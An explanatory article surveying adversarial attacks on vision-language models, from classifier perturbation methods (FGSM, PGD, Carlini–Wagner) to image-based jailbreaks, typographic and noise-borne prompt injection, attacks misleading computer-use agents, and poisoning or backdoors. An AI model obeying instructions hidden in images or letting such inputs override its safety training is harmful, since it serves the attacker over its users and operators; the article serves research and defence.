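# Adversarial attacks on large vision-language models and their relation to attacks on smaller networks

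## Adversarial examples and how a vision-language model reads an image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known kind is a photograph with computed noise added, too faint for a person to notice, that makes the model name the wrong object. Researchers first studied adversarial examples on image classifiers, networks that give a picture one label from a fixed list. They later turned to large vision-language models (LVLMs), which are language models that take images as well as text and answer in text. An attacker can make an LVLM describe a scene that is not in the picture, or comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Most of the methods for doing this date from work on classifiers between 2013 and 2017.

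### The discovery in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". Until then it seemed safe to assume that a network which labels a photograph correctly will also label its near-copies correctly. They tested this by search. They took an image x that the network got right, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while every pixel value stayed in its legal range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they used a standard optimizer to minimize a weighted sum of two things: the size of the change, and the network's loss for the wrong label. (The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's output fits a given label; training consists of lowering it.)

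The search worked on every network tested. It altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, the classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet recognition contest, labeled them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some of these changes also worked on networks other than the one they were computed for. Examples made for one small digit network fooled a second network 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise never fooled it.

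In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trace the general idea of feeding doctored inputs to a classifier back to work from 2004. The new finding in 2013 was that very small changes to an image could fool a deep network.

The change added to the input is the perturbation, written δ. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest δ that works. Most later researchers instead fix a limit on δ and do as much damage as possible within it. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, the most that any single pixel value may change. With ε = 8/255, each pixel's red, green and blue values may each move up or down by at most eight levels out of 255. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) also lists a limit on the number of values changed, which permits large changes in a few places. The per-value budget is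 a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the change. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to 16 levels or fewer because changes of that size look like slight noise, if they are visible at all.

### Why many tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that even a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. Early guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

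Take a model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score w·x. Add a perturbation and the score becomes

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ.

The attacker wants to make w·δ as large as possible while no entry of δ exceeds ε in absolute value. The best choice is to raise every value with a positive weight by ε and lower every value with a negative weight by ε, which gives δ = ε · sign(w). The small changes to the n values together raise the score by ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. This increase grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though the limit ε stays the same.

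A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If these values are on a scale from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.01, and ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, the aligned perturbation moves the score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 150,528, which is about 47. If the changes stay the same size but their signs are random, their contributions mostly cancel, and the sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of ε · m · √n, about 0.12. The aligned change therefore has 388 times the effect of a typical random one, though both alter every value by exactly eight levels. Even an aligned change of one level per value moves the score by nearly 6. This is also why the digits in the 2013 experiment could still be classified correctly under heavy random noise.

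A deep network is not a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close enough to one, since designers favour near-linear components that are easy to train. Around a given image, they replaced the network's loss L by its best linear approximation. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, then plays the part of w: it holds one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks, computes it in a single pass. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

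x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where y is the correct label. For a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s the formula gives the worst possible perturbation, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network for all ten digits got 89.4% of its adversarial examples wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The budget in both tests was a quarter of the full pixel range, which would be glaring in a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it on the ground that the digits are almost pure black and white, so that people still read them easily.

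The linearity explanation has only partly held up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that networks are less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. This undercuts the claim that a network stays linear between an image and its adversarial version. It doesn't undercut the argument that many small aligned changes add up, and it suggests an obvious improvement to the gradient-sign method.

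### From one step to many

If the network bends, a gradient computed at the original image is a poor guide to what happens eight levels away. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many short steps, computed a fresh gradient at each, and after each step clipped the image back into the budget. This is the core of projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack behind a large part of the later work. One update reads

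δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ, y)), −ε, +ε),

where α is the step size. A second clip keeps x + δ between 0 and 255. Suppose ε is eight levels and a pixel value starts at 100. It may wander anywhere from 92 to 108, and a step that carries it to 109 puts it back at 108. A value that starts at 252 can go no higher than 255. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one level, and at this budget their rule gives ten steps. To steer the model towards a chosen label, the attacker puts that label in the loss and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

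On 50,000 photographs, the one-step method halved the accuracy of a classifier called Inception v3 even at the smallest limits on pixel change, but it hardly improved until the limit reached 32 levels. The iterative attacks found finer perturbations and fooled the classifier more often.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether PGD finds a perturbation close to the worst one the budget allows. It could get stuck on a low peak, because the loss has many separate peaks. They started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of several images. The runs ended on different peaks, but these were almost equal in height, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture concerns small networks trained on small images, and the experiments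 could not rule out a rare, much higher peak. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, were still using PGD to degrade the answers of two open LVLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision.

### From pixels to words

Following an image through a vision-language model helps explain why a method for classifiers works on these models at all. The original LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a convenient example because it has so few parts.

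The image first enters a vision encoder, which cuts it into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The encoder is a transformer, the same kind of network that underlies language models, and its layers mix information between patches, so each vector also reflects the patch's surroundings. The number of patches varies between models. According to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the open models InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 both use patches 14 pixels wide, but InternVL3.5 uses images 448 pixels wide and Gemma 3 uses images 896 pixels wide. InternVL3.5 therefore has 1,024 patches per image and Gemma 3 has 4,096.

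The connector then converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, by a vector called its embedding, and the encoder's vectors do not match these embeddings in length or layout. LLaVA's connector converts them with a single matrix W. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a more elaborate design, in which a small two-layer network merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

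The language model then receives a single sequence containing the converted image vectors and the embeddings of the user's question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model of the same family, where the patch vectors sit in the context like any other token embeddings. The language model uses the sequence to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

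Newer training methods have not eliminated this layout. Qwen3.5's developers trained it from the start on mixed text, images and video, but *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes it as also having a vision encoder whose output joins the stream of text tokens.

The language model never receives the pixels, which is important for an attacker. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. If a perturbation pushes the encoder's vectors towards those of a different picture, the language model cannot check them against the original image.

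### CLIP, and why other models borrow it

LLaVA's encoder came from CLIP, a pair of networks that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network turns an image into an embedding, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

Training goes batch by batch. A batch holds N = 32,768 image–text pairs, and the networks embed all of them. For image i and text j, the similarity sᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. This gives a table of N × N similarities, over a billion of them, in which only the N entries on the diagonal belong to real pairs. The loss treats each row as a multiple-choice question (which of these texts belongs to this image?) and each column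 as the reverse question:

L = −(1/2N) · Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ].

The temperature τ, which training also adjusts, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between nearly equal similarity scores. Lowering L pulls matching images and texts together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Radford and colleagues first tried training the network to predict the words of each caption. When they trained it only to match captions with images, it learned to recognize ImageNet's categories four times as efficiently as their best word-predicting version.

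An encoder trained this way suits an LVLM well. Its vectors already reflect distinctions that people make in captions, and its weights are free to download, which saves the expense of training an encoder. Liu and colleagues could start by training only the matrix W, on 595,000 image–text pairs, with the encoder and language model frozen. They later trained the language model too, but kept the encoder frozen. The parts are so interchangeable that Yang and colleagues built 210 models by combining 70 encoders with three small language models.

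SigLIP, the main successor to CLIP, replaces the multiple-choice loss with a sigmoid loss (*Firebolt-VL*, 2026), so training scores each image–text pair separately as a match or a mismatch. Gemma 3 has an encoder of this type. Qwen3-VL's encoder starts from the public SigLIP-2 weights, but its developers trained it further, together with the rest of the model, on more than two trillion tokens.

When a developer leaves a public encoder unchanged, anyone can download an exact copy of the first stage of the model and look for perturbations that fool it. Further training makes the public copy less exact, though only experiments can show by how much. Jain and colleagues add that pretrained encoders carry over the weaknesses already known from classifiers.

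### Attacking an answer instead of a label

A classifier's usual loss is −log p(y | x), the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label y. An LVLM has no fixed list of labels, but it does assign a probability to any answer one cares to write down. Liu and colleagues give the formula. For an answer made of tokens a₁ to a_K, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of each token given the image, the question and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the loss becomes

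L(x, a) = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | x, question, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁).

Backpropagation can handle every operation between the pixels and this number: the encoder's layers, the connector, the language model's layers and the final conversion to probabilities. The only step in ordinary use that it can't handle is the choice of the next token. The attacker avoids that step by fixing the answer in advance, so the model only has to compute the probability of each token in that answer. Training uses the same calculation to find the gradient with respect to the weights, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and finds the gradient with respect to the image.

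PGD therefore needs no change beyond the new loss. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023) describes this attack on OpenFlamingo, an early open LVLM. The attacker either raises the loss of the correct caption, so that the model gets it wrong, or lowers the loss of a chosen caption, so that the model produces it. If the answer is one token long, the loss has the same form as the classifier's.

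Longer answers complicate the attack. If each of twenty target tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.12, yet a model that always picks the most likely token will still produce it word for word. If even one target token ranks second, the same model will depart from the target answer. An attacker who only wants to spoil the output might make one correct caption unlikely but leave its paraphrases likely, though this offers little protection in practice. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a model with an ordinary CLIP encoder had a captioning score of 121.3 on clean photographs, which fell under attack to 12.9 at a budget of 4/255 and to 6.3 at 8/255.

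### Models that turn images into discrete tokens

Some models pass the image through a tokenizer, which replaces each of the encoder's vectors with the nearest entry in a finite codebook, so that the image becomes a sequence of symbols much like text. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) explains that a small change to a vector usually leaves its nearest entry, and therefore the output, the same. The output jumps only when the vector crosses the boundary between two entries. The gradient through this step is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot use it to decide how to change the pixels.

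Two attacks got around this obstacle. The first ran the image through the codebook as normal but computed the gradient as if that step were not there. The second ignored the codebook and pushed the vectors as far as possible from their original positions just before the codebook would replace them, on the reasoning that vectors that move far enough will be matched to different entries. It needs only the tokenizer's encoder, which has between a hundredth and a tenth as many parameters as the language model. On classifiers built from three tokenizers, it often did nearly as much damage as an attack on the whole system, though it fell further behind at small budgets.

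The tokenizers themselves gave no protection against these attacks. With the UniTok tokenizer, accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 67.3% to zero at a perturbation budget of 2/255. Without access to the language model, Bhagwatkar and colleagues could also make it output a caption of their choice by perturbing an image until its tokens matched those of another picture that fitted the caption.

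## How the attacks are classified

Attacks are usually classified first by how much of the victim model the attacker can access. The attack on image tokenizers, for example, needed the tokenizer's encoder but not the language model behind it. Three other axes matter about as much: which input the attacker changes, what result the attacker wants, and what kind of system the victim is. The four axes are largely independent. An attacker with full access may want any wrong answer or one exact sentence, and may target an image encoder alone or a robot.

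### Access to the victim

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute gradients through the whole model, as in the attacks on OpenFlamingo's captions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a stricter definition that also requires knowledge of the training data. Hardly anyone outside the company that develops a commercial model has such access to it. Researchers still study these attacks mainly because, as NIST notes, they test a system or a proposed defence against the worst case.

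In a grey-box attack, the attacker has part of the victim. For an LVLM this is usually the vision encoder. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PA-Attack*, set out how this changes the optimization problem. An attacker who has the whole model g looks for a perturbation that changes its answer to a question q:

maximize L( g(x, q), g(x + δ, q) ),

where L measures how far apart the two answers are. An attacker who has only the encoder f changes the image's vectors instead:

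maximize L( f(x), f(x + δ) ).

The formula no longer includes the question, so the perturbation isn't fitted to one question or task. Each gradient also takes less compute, because the encoder is much smaller than the language model. Mei and colleagues pushed the vectors away from their original values, towards the averaged vectors of a group of very different images. This reduced scores by an average of 75.1% across several tasks and victim models.

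In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the victim model's internals. One option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on surrogate models and uses it unchanged on the victim. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used three versions of CLIP as surrogates to attack commercial models such as GPT-4.5.

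In a query-based attack, the attacker sends inputs to the victim model and uses its answers to improve the perturbation. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, where the model returns numerical confidences, from decision-based attacks, where it returns only its final answer. With scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. A final answer often stays the same after a small change, so it gives the attacker less information. Against classifiers, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

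Attackers can combine surrogate models with queries to the victim model. According to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the 2023 attack AttackVLM begins with a perturbation computed on surrogates and then refines it with queries. An attacker can also query the victim to train a surrogate that imitates it.

### Which input the attacker changes

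Images are the easiest input to attack with gradients because an attacker can change pixel values by tiny amounts. To change the text, an attacker has to replace, insert or delete whole tokens, usually while preserving the meaning. A typical text attack adds a computed string of characters to the end of a request.

Some attacks change both the image and the text. Mei and colleagues mention one that optimizes an image and a text suffix together. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) describes an earlier method for encoders that match images with captions, the Set-level Guidance Attack, which uses several sizes of the image and several matching captions at once. The attacker hopes that the resulting adversarial example will transfer to other models better than one fitted to a single image-caption pair.

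Audio and video attacks follow the same principle. NIST cites an attack that can make a speech-to-text model output any sentence the attacker chooses, using a waveform that sounds very similar to an existing recording. In a video, the attacker may perturb every frame or only a few.

*Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) classifies attacks mainly by input modality. Jain and colleagues argue against this because the same construction can work through an image or through sound, so sorting by modality separates attacks that belong together.

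### What the attacker wants

Let L(x, a) again be the loss of an answer a for image x, which is high when the model finds that answer improbable. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer, and makes the correct one improbable:

maximize L(x + δ, a_correct), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the answer and makes it probable:

minimize L(x + δ, a_target), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

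Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a beach. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong description, such as a parked car or an empty room. A targeted attack whose target is "a bowl of fruit" succeeds only if the model describes a bowl of fruit.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, give little importance to the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks because, they argue, a small change to the objective turns one kind into the other. *DarkLLM* (2026), for example, reports untargeted tests of one method on zero-shot classification and captioning, and targeted tests on the captions of commercial models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Targeted attacks are still harder, since they must produce a specific output while untargeted attacks can produce any wrong one, so little can be inferred about one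 kind from the success rate of the other.

Even two targeted attacks may not be comparable, because researchers test for success in different ways but report every result as a percentage called the attack success rate. Liu and colleagues list several of these tests. The strictest requires the model's output to match the target exactly, while a looser one only requires the output to contain it. For open-ended answers, many researchers check whether the meaning has changed in the intended way, using human judges, text-similarity formulas or another language model.

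Attackers can also aim for a jailbreak, in which the model complies with a request it was trained to refuse. Jain and colleagues write this goal as maximizing the probability that the output contains harmful content. In practice, according to Liu and colleagues, most attackers who use perturbations optimize for an affirmative reply, which is the targeted formula with a compliant answer as the target. Attackers can also jailbreak a model without a perturbation, by wording a prompt cleverly or tampering with the training data.

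Some goals fit neither formula well. "Verbose images" make models such as BLIP-2 write needlessly long answers, which wastes the operator's time and electricity. Liu and colleagues classify this attack as targeted, though the attacker has no particular text in mind. It seems to fit better in NIST's scheme, which treats attacks that increase energy use and delay as attacks on a system's availability, separate from those that make its output wrong.

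### The victim

The simplest target model is a contrastive encoder such as CLIP, used on its own, for example to find photographs that match a caption. In that case, an attack succeeds when the encoder returns the wrong photographs. A captioner only describes images. An open LVLM such as LLaVA also answers questions, and anyone can download it and use its gradients to attack it.

A commercial LVLM runs on its owner's servers. Two examples are GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. Such a product may include other components besides the model. In 2023, researchers who attacked Google's chatbot Bard found that it also had a face detector and a toxic-image detector, which they had to fool separately.

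An agent is a model that takes actions, such as clicking on a web page or calling another program. Liu and colleagues describe an attack on agents that work from screenshots of web pages. Changing one image, which took up only a small part of the screenshot, made agents built on GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude misbehave in some cases.

A robot's model turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and an attacker might want to make the arm miss a cup. The attacker may have to place the perturbation in the room as a printed patch or sticker. It then has to keep working as distance, angle and lighting change, a difficulty that NIST describes for earlier attacks on road-sign classifiers.

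### Readable text and poisoned training data

In a typographic attack, the attacker writes readable words into an image. FigStep, for example, turns a forbidden question into an image of text and pairs it with a harmless typed instruction. Jain and colleagues list its average success rate as 82.5%. The attacker doesn't have to compute a gradient or keep the pixel changes small, and black letters on a white background change some values by all 255 levels. The encoder reads the words correctly, and the failure comes afterwards, when the model acts on them.

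An attacker can hide an instruction in an image as printed text or as computed noise, and the model may obey either. These attacks use clearly different methods but can have the same goal. Liu and colleagues call both "prompt injection". On the four axes, the noise version is a targeted attack on the image.

Simple manipulations may also matter more outside the laboratory. NIST reports a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of optimizing perturbations.

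In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that the trained model makes mistakes on ordinary inputs. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. Adversarial examples leave the model unchanged and alter only its input.

An image's appearance doesn't determine which kind of attack it belongs to. Shadowcast, a poisoning method, uses training images that look unaltered, much like adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues describe a "test-time backdoor", in which a perturbed image makes the model respond to a trigger in the text. They classify it as a backdoor attack, although the attacker never alters the training data. NIST says backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the test data, so this one wouldn't qualify and is instead an adversarial example with an unusual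 target behaviour.

### Two published schemes

Liu and colleagues sort attacks on LVLMs into four types: adversarial attacks, jailbreaks, prompt injection, and poisoning or backdoors. They subdivide adversarial attacks by the attacker's access to the model, jailbreaks by technique, and prompt injections by whether the attacker uses one modality or several. Readers can easily look up a familiar name, but the types overlap, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because jailbreaks are defined by their purpose and the other three by how and when the attacker manipulates the data.

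Jain and colleagues classify every attack by its purpose. Integrity attacks make the output wrong, safety attacks produce forbidden content, control attacks make the model follow the attacker's instructions, and training-time attacks corrupt the model before use. They classify the attacker's access separately, so any purpose can be combined with any level of access.

This scheme is more consistent, but its fourth family concerns the stage of the attack as much as its purpose. ImgTrojan implants a backdoor to jailbreak a model, so Jain and colleagues counted it in two families. Liu and colleagues had already classified it twice for the same reason.

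Sorting by purpose also makes it harder to compare these attacks with attacks on classifiers, because an image perturbed by PGD may fall under integrity, safety or control, depending on the text the attacker put into the loss. Liu and colleagues' first type keeps more of these attacks together, and they judge its techniques to be very similar to those used against smaller models. Jailbreaks, however, have no counterpart among attacks on ordinary classifiers, which have no safety training to override.

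### Three meanings of "grey-box"

The surveys also disagree about access. The table shows which label each gives to the same situation.

| What the attacker uses | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own encoder | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box |
| Surrogate models only | grey-box | black-box | black-box |
| The victim's answers only | black-box | grey-box | black-box |

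Liu and colleagues argue that a surrogate gives partial knowledge of the victim because the two models are similar. Zhang and colleagues argue that a query extracts information from the victim itself, while a surrogate reveals nothing about it directly. Both arguments are sensible, but they lead to opposite labels. Li and colleagues and *HQA-VLAttack* follow the more common usage, in which transfer attacks and query attacks are both black-box.

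Publications can therefore classify the same attack differently. Liu and colleagues classify the attack on Bard, which was computed on surrogate models, as grey-box, while Jain and colleagues classify it as black-box. Liu and colleagues also classify AttackVLM as grey-box, but Jain and colleagues list it under both labels in one table and only under black-box in another. Mei and colleagues classify the transfer version of AttackVLM as black-box and the encoder-only version as grey-box.

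Attacks are hard to classify partly because the label depends on the victim as well as the method. For example, a perturbation computed on the CLIP encoder inside the original LLaVA is a grey-box attack against LLaVA, because the attacker has an exact copy of one component. The same image is a transfer attack when used against a commercial model with an unknown encoder. The term "grey-box" is most useful when it means that the attacker has a copy of part of the actual victim.

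### What 65 works cover

Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities. Of these, 58 include images or video among their inputs and 9 include audio, with some including both. Only 4 deal with video specifically. Black-box access is assumed in 36 works, white-box in 16 and grey-box in 4, while 9 combine several levels of access. By purpose, 20 works concern integrity, 21 safety, 14 control and 11 training. These add up to 66 because ImgTrojan is counted under two purposes.

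Most of the works are black-box, but this group includes attacks that do not compute perturbations on surrogates or through queries, such as FigStep and an attack that puts pop-ups in front of computer-use agents. This majority therefore does not mean that most researchers use those two methods. The proportions also depend on how attacks are labelled. Liu and colleagues' table of adversarial attacks, which leaves out most jailbreaks, has 18 entries: 10 white-box, 7 grey-box and 1 black-box.

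The counts also depend on what Jain and colleagues chose to include. They searched only Semantic Scholar and accepted only peer-reviewed work in English, which excludes preprints, where new attacks often appear first. The attacked model had to handle at least two kinds of input and have a language model at its core, so the survey omits attacks tested only on CLIP, an early captioning network or plain image classifiers. It also excludes studies of ordinary errors, bias or fairness unless they involve an attacker.

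The list doesn't strictly follow these rules. It includes the 2018 speech-to-text attack that NIST cites and a 2017 attack that sends inaudible commands to voice assistants, which is one of the four grey-box entries. Jain and colleagues interpret the shortage of audio and video work as a research gap, not as a sign that those inputs are safer.

### The main cases on the four axes

The main families of attack on vision-language systems, and the tests researchers use on hardened encoders, fall on the four axes as follows. Under goal, "both" means untargeted and targeted.

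| Case | Access | Input changed | Goal | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a caption | white-box | image | both | captioner, open LVLM |
| Overriding safety training with an image | white-box, with attempts at transfer | image | jailbreak | open LVLM |
| Using only the victim's answers | black-box by query | mostly image | both | open and commercial LVLMs |
| Making a commercial model describe a different image | black-box by transfer | image | targeted | commercial LVLM |
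| One perturbation for many prompts and images | white-box, sometimes black-box by transfer | image | both | mostly open LVLM |
| Changing image and text together | white-box or black-box by transfer | image and text | mostly untargeted, some jailbreaks | contrastive encoder, open LVLM |
| Misleading a computer-use agent | white-box, grey-box or black-box by transfer | image | targeted | agent |
| Disrupting a robot | mostly white-box | mostly image | both | robot |
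| Testing a hardened encoder | mostly white-box | image | both | contrastive encoder, open LVLM |

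## Changing a caption: a 2017 captioning network and large models since 2023

An attacker who has a captioning model's weights can make it describe something not in the picture. Researchers did this to a small captioning network in 2017 and to a large vision-language model in 2023. Both attacks changed only the image, used gradients from the whole model and could target an exact sentence, so they allow a fairly direct comparison of the two generations of models.

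### The Carlini–Wagner loss

The 2017 attack borrowed its loss from work on classifiers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found adversarial examples 2 to 10 times closer to the original image than earlier attacks had. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and a loss for the target label, but they chose a different loss. A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Carlini and Wagner worked with the logits. In the form given in *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018), their loss for an altered image x′ and a target label t is

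f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ),

where Zᵢ is the logit of label i. The difference measures how far the target trails the best of the other labels. Suppose the logits are 9 for "dog", 7 for "wolf" and 2 for "ostrich", and the attacker wants "ostrich". The loss is then 9 − 2 = 7. It reaches zero when "ostrich" draws level, and κ sets how far ahead "ostrich" must get before the loss stops falling.

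The usual loss, −log p, keeps rewarding extra confidence after the attack has succeeded. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the margin loss stops rewarding it at that point, so the optimizer can work entirely on making the change smaller.

Working with logits also helps against vanishing gradients. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that when a classifier gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual untargeted loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the classifier looks robust when it isn't. They showed this on a defended classifier whose gradients were almost all exactly zero. Dividing its logits by a constant did not change its decisions but let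 PGD find many more adversarial examples.

### Show-and-Fool

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, named their attack Show-and-Fool after its target, the captioning network Show-and-Tell. Show-and-Tell first turns the picture into a vector using Inception-v3, the convolutional network that Kurakin and colleagues had attacked as a classifier. A recurrent network then writes the caption one word at a time, updating a second vector after each word as a kind of memory.

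Let zₜ(k) be the logit of word k at position t, and let Sₜ be the word that the attacker wants there. The loss for a target caption is

loss = Σₜ max( maxₖ≠Sₜ zₜ(k) − zₜ(Sₜ), −κ ).

This is the Carlini–Wagner loss applied once per word, with the vocabulary as the list of labels. At each position, the network receives the earlier words of the target caption as input, as in the attacks on LVLMs. A target word that already leads by κ contributes no gradient, so the updates depend only on words that don't yet have that lead. This suits the attack because each target word only needs to rank first.

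The full attack minimizes c · loss + ‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel changes and c sets the balance between the two terms. Chen and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each variable according to its past gradients. They kept pixel values in the valid range without clipping by writing each one as the hyperbolic tangent of a free variable, which lies between −1 and 1. They started with c = 1, multiplied it by ten repeatedly until the attack worked, and then searched for a smaller value that still worked. A run of 1,000 steps took about 38 seconds per image.

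The attack on the 2017 captioning network was tested on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned pictures. The target for each was the caption the network had given another photograph, and the attack succeeded only if the network produced that exact caption. It succeeded 95.8% of the time. In one case, the network captioned a photograph of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed."

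The average length of δ was 2.213 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, Inception-v3's usual input size, this means each pixel value typically changes by about half a level out of 255. Saving the image with whole-number pixel values could disturb changes this small.

Chen and colleagues also tried the negative log-probability of the caption, the loss that later researchers used on LVLMs. Attacks with this loss succeeded 95.4% of the time, with slightly smaller changes to the image. They still recommended the margin loss for defended models because of vanishing gradients. Vanishing gradients are less of a danger in a targeted attack, because the derivative of −log p with respect to the target word's logit is p − 1, which stays close to −1 as long as the word is improbable.

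Their second method only requires certain keywords to appear somewhere in the caption. For each keyword Kⱼ, the attack computes the margin at every position and keeps the smallest:

loss = Σⱼ minₜ max( maxₖ≠Kⱼ zₜ(k) − zₜ(Kⱼ), −κ ).

When the attacker specifies only keywords, there is no complete target sentence to feed to the network. Chen and colleagues instead started with the original caption and replaced it every five steps with the network's current caption. They also had to keep the attack from favoring several keywords at the same position. If "dog" and "cat" are the two likeliest second words, both have a small loss, but only one can appear there. So once one keyword ranks first at a position, the attack gives the others a very large loss there, which pushes them to other positions. The attack succeeded 97.1% of the time with one keyword, 97.5% with two and 96.0% with three. With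 the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", it changed the caption of a cake photograph to "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee."

The perturbations were less effective when transferred to another captioner. Chen and colleagues fed their adversarial images to Show-Attend-and-Tell, which can attend to different parts of a picture as it writes. They scored the resulting captions with BLEU-4, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. With κ = 10 and a large c, the captions scored 0.245 against the target caption and 0.066 against the original. On unaltered photographs, the two networks' captions scored only 0.352 against each other, so 0.245 is a fairly good result. Chen and colleagues call the examples highly transferable.

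The changes that transferred, however, were about ten times as large as in the main experiment, or roughly five levels per value. With changes of less than one level, the second captioner's output still resembled the original caption more than the target. The two captioners also used the same type of encoder and were trained on the same photographs, which probably made transfer easier.

### Whether captioners differ from classifiers

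Chen and colleagues argue that attacking a captioner is inherently different from attacking a classifier, and harder. If every possible caption counts as a label, the number of labels is almost endless, and only a tiny fraction of possible images produce any given caption. Many captions also mean the same thing, so changing the caption doesn't necessarily make it wrong.

They supported this with an experiment on 800 photographs, in which they attacked only the Inception-v3 classifier, using Carlini and Wagner's attack and the iterative gradient-sign method. Both attacks made the classifier output the target label every time. When Show-and-Tell captioned the altered images, the target label or a broader term for it ("vegetable" or "food" for "broccoli") appeared in only 22.4% of captions for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 34.5% for the gradient-sign method. This test was much easier to pass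 than an exact match, and the changes to the images were larger than in Show-and-Fool.

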